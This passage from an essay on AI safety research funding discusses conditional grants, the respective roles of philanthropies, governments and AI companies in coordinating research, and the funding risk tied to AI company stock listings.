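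Resolution's grant is also partly conditional. Resolution will receive $108 million, plus up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. This gives Coefficient some control over Resolution's growth. Funders could similarly make later payments depend on test results, or on whether a team's work fits what other teams need.

Philanthropies may not want to use this power too often. Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", because they often know more about their work than the funder does. A good compromise would be to specify what a component must do and when the funder will review it, but let the researchers decide how to build it.

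Governments can stop paths and move money too, as ARIA did when it cancelled its competition. Unlike philanthropies, they can also pass laws that require companies to test their systems in a certain way. If several companies had to pass the same test, researchers could compare rival methods more easily, but a badly chosen test could push every company towards the same mistake.

AI companies come closest to Groves's position, because they can move researchers and computers between projects and try a method on their strongest models. OpenAI says outside researchers often struggle to do work that needs such models. A method also has little effect unless companies use it, so outside researchers need to know which methods would fit the companies' systems.

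However, companies have other priorities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five large AI companies. Resolution chose to remain independent because it thought urgent work inside a company could draw researchers away from unusual approaches. No company can order a competitor to stop pursuing a failing path or to share a promising one.

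Philanthropies could pay for new teams at neglected components, governments could run common tests, and companies could provide access to their models. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is a small example of this division of work, since it paid for outside research without influencing which projects the UK institute chose. Somebody would still have to maintain the list of components and notice when two results could be combined. The institute did some of this for debate, but its list covered only that agenda.

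All three may depend on the same source of money. Companies pay for safety research out of their revenue and investment, and much of the expected growth in philanthropy would come from people who own shares in them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* suggests that the field could soon receive nearly $5 billion a year, about as much as philanthropists had given it in total by mid-2026. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two companies' stock market listings. If the shares sold for much less than expected, several funders might have to cut their grants at once. A funder can protect its backup paths by setting aside several years of funding for them.
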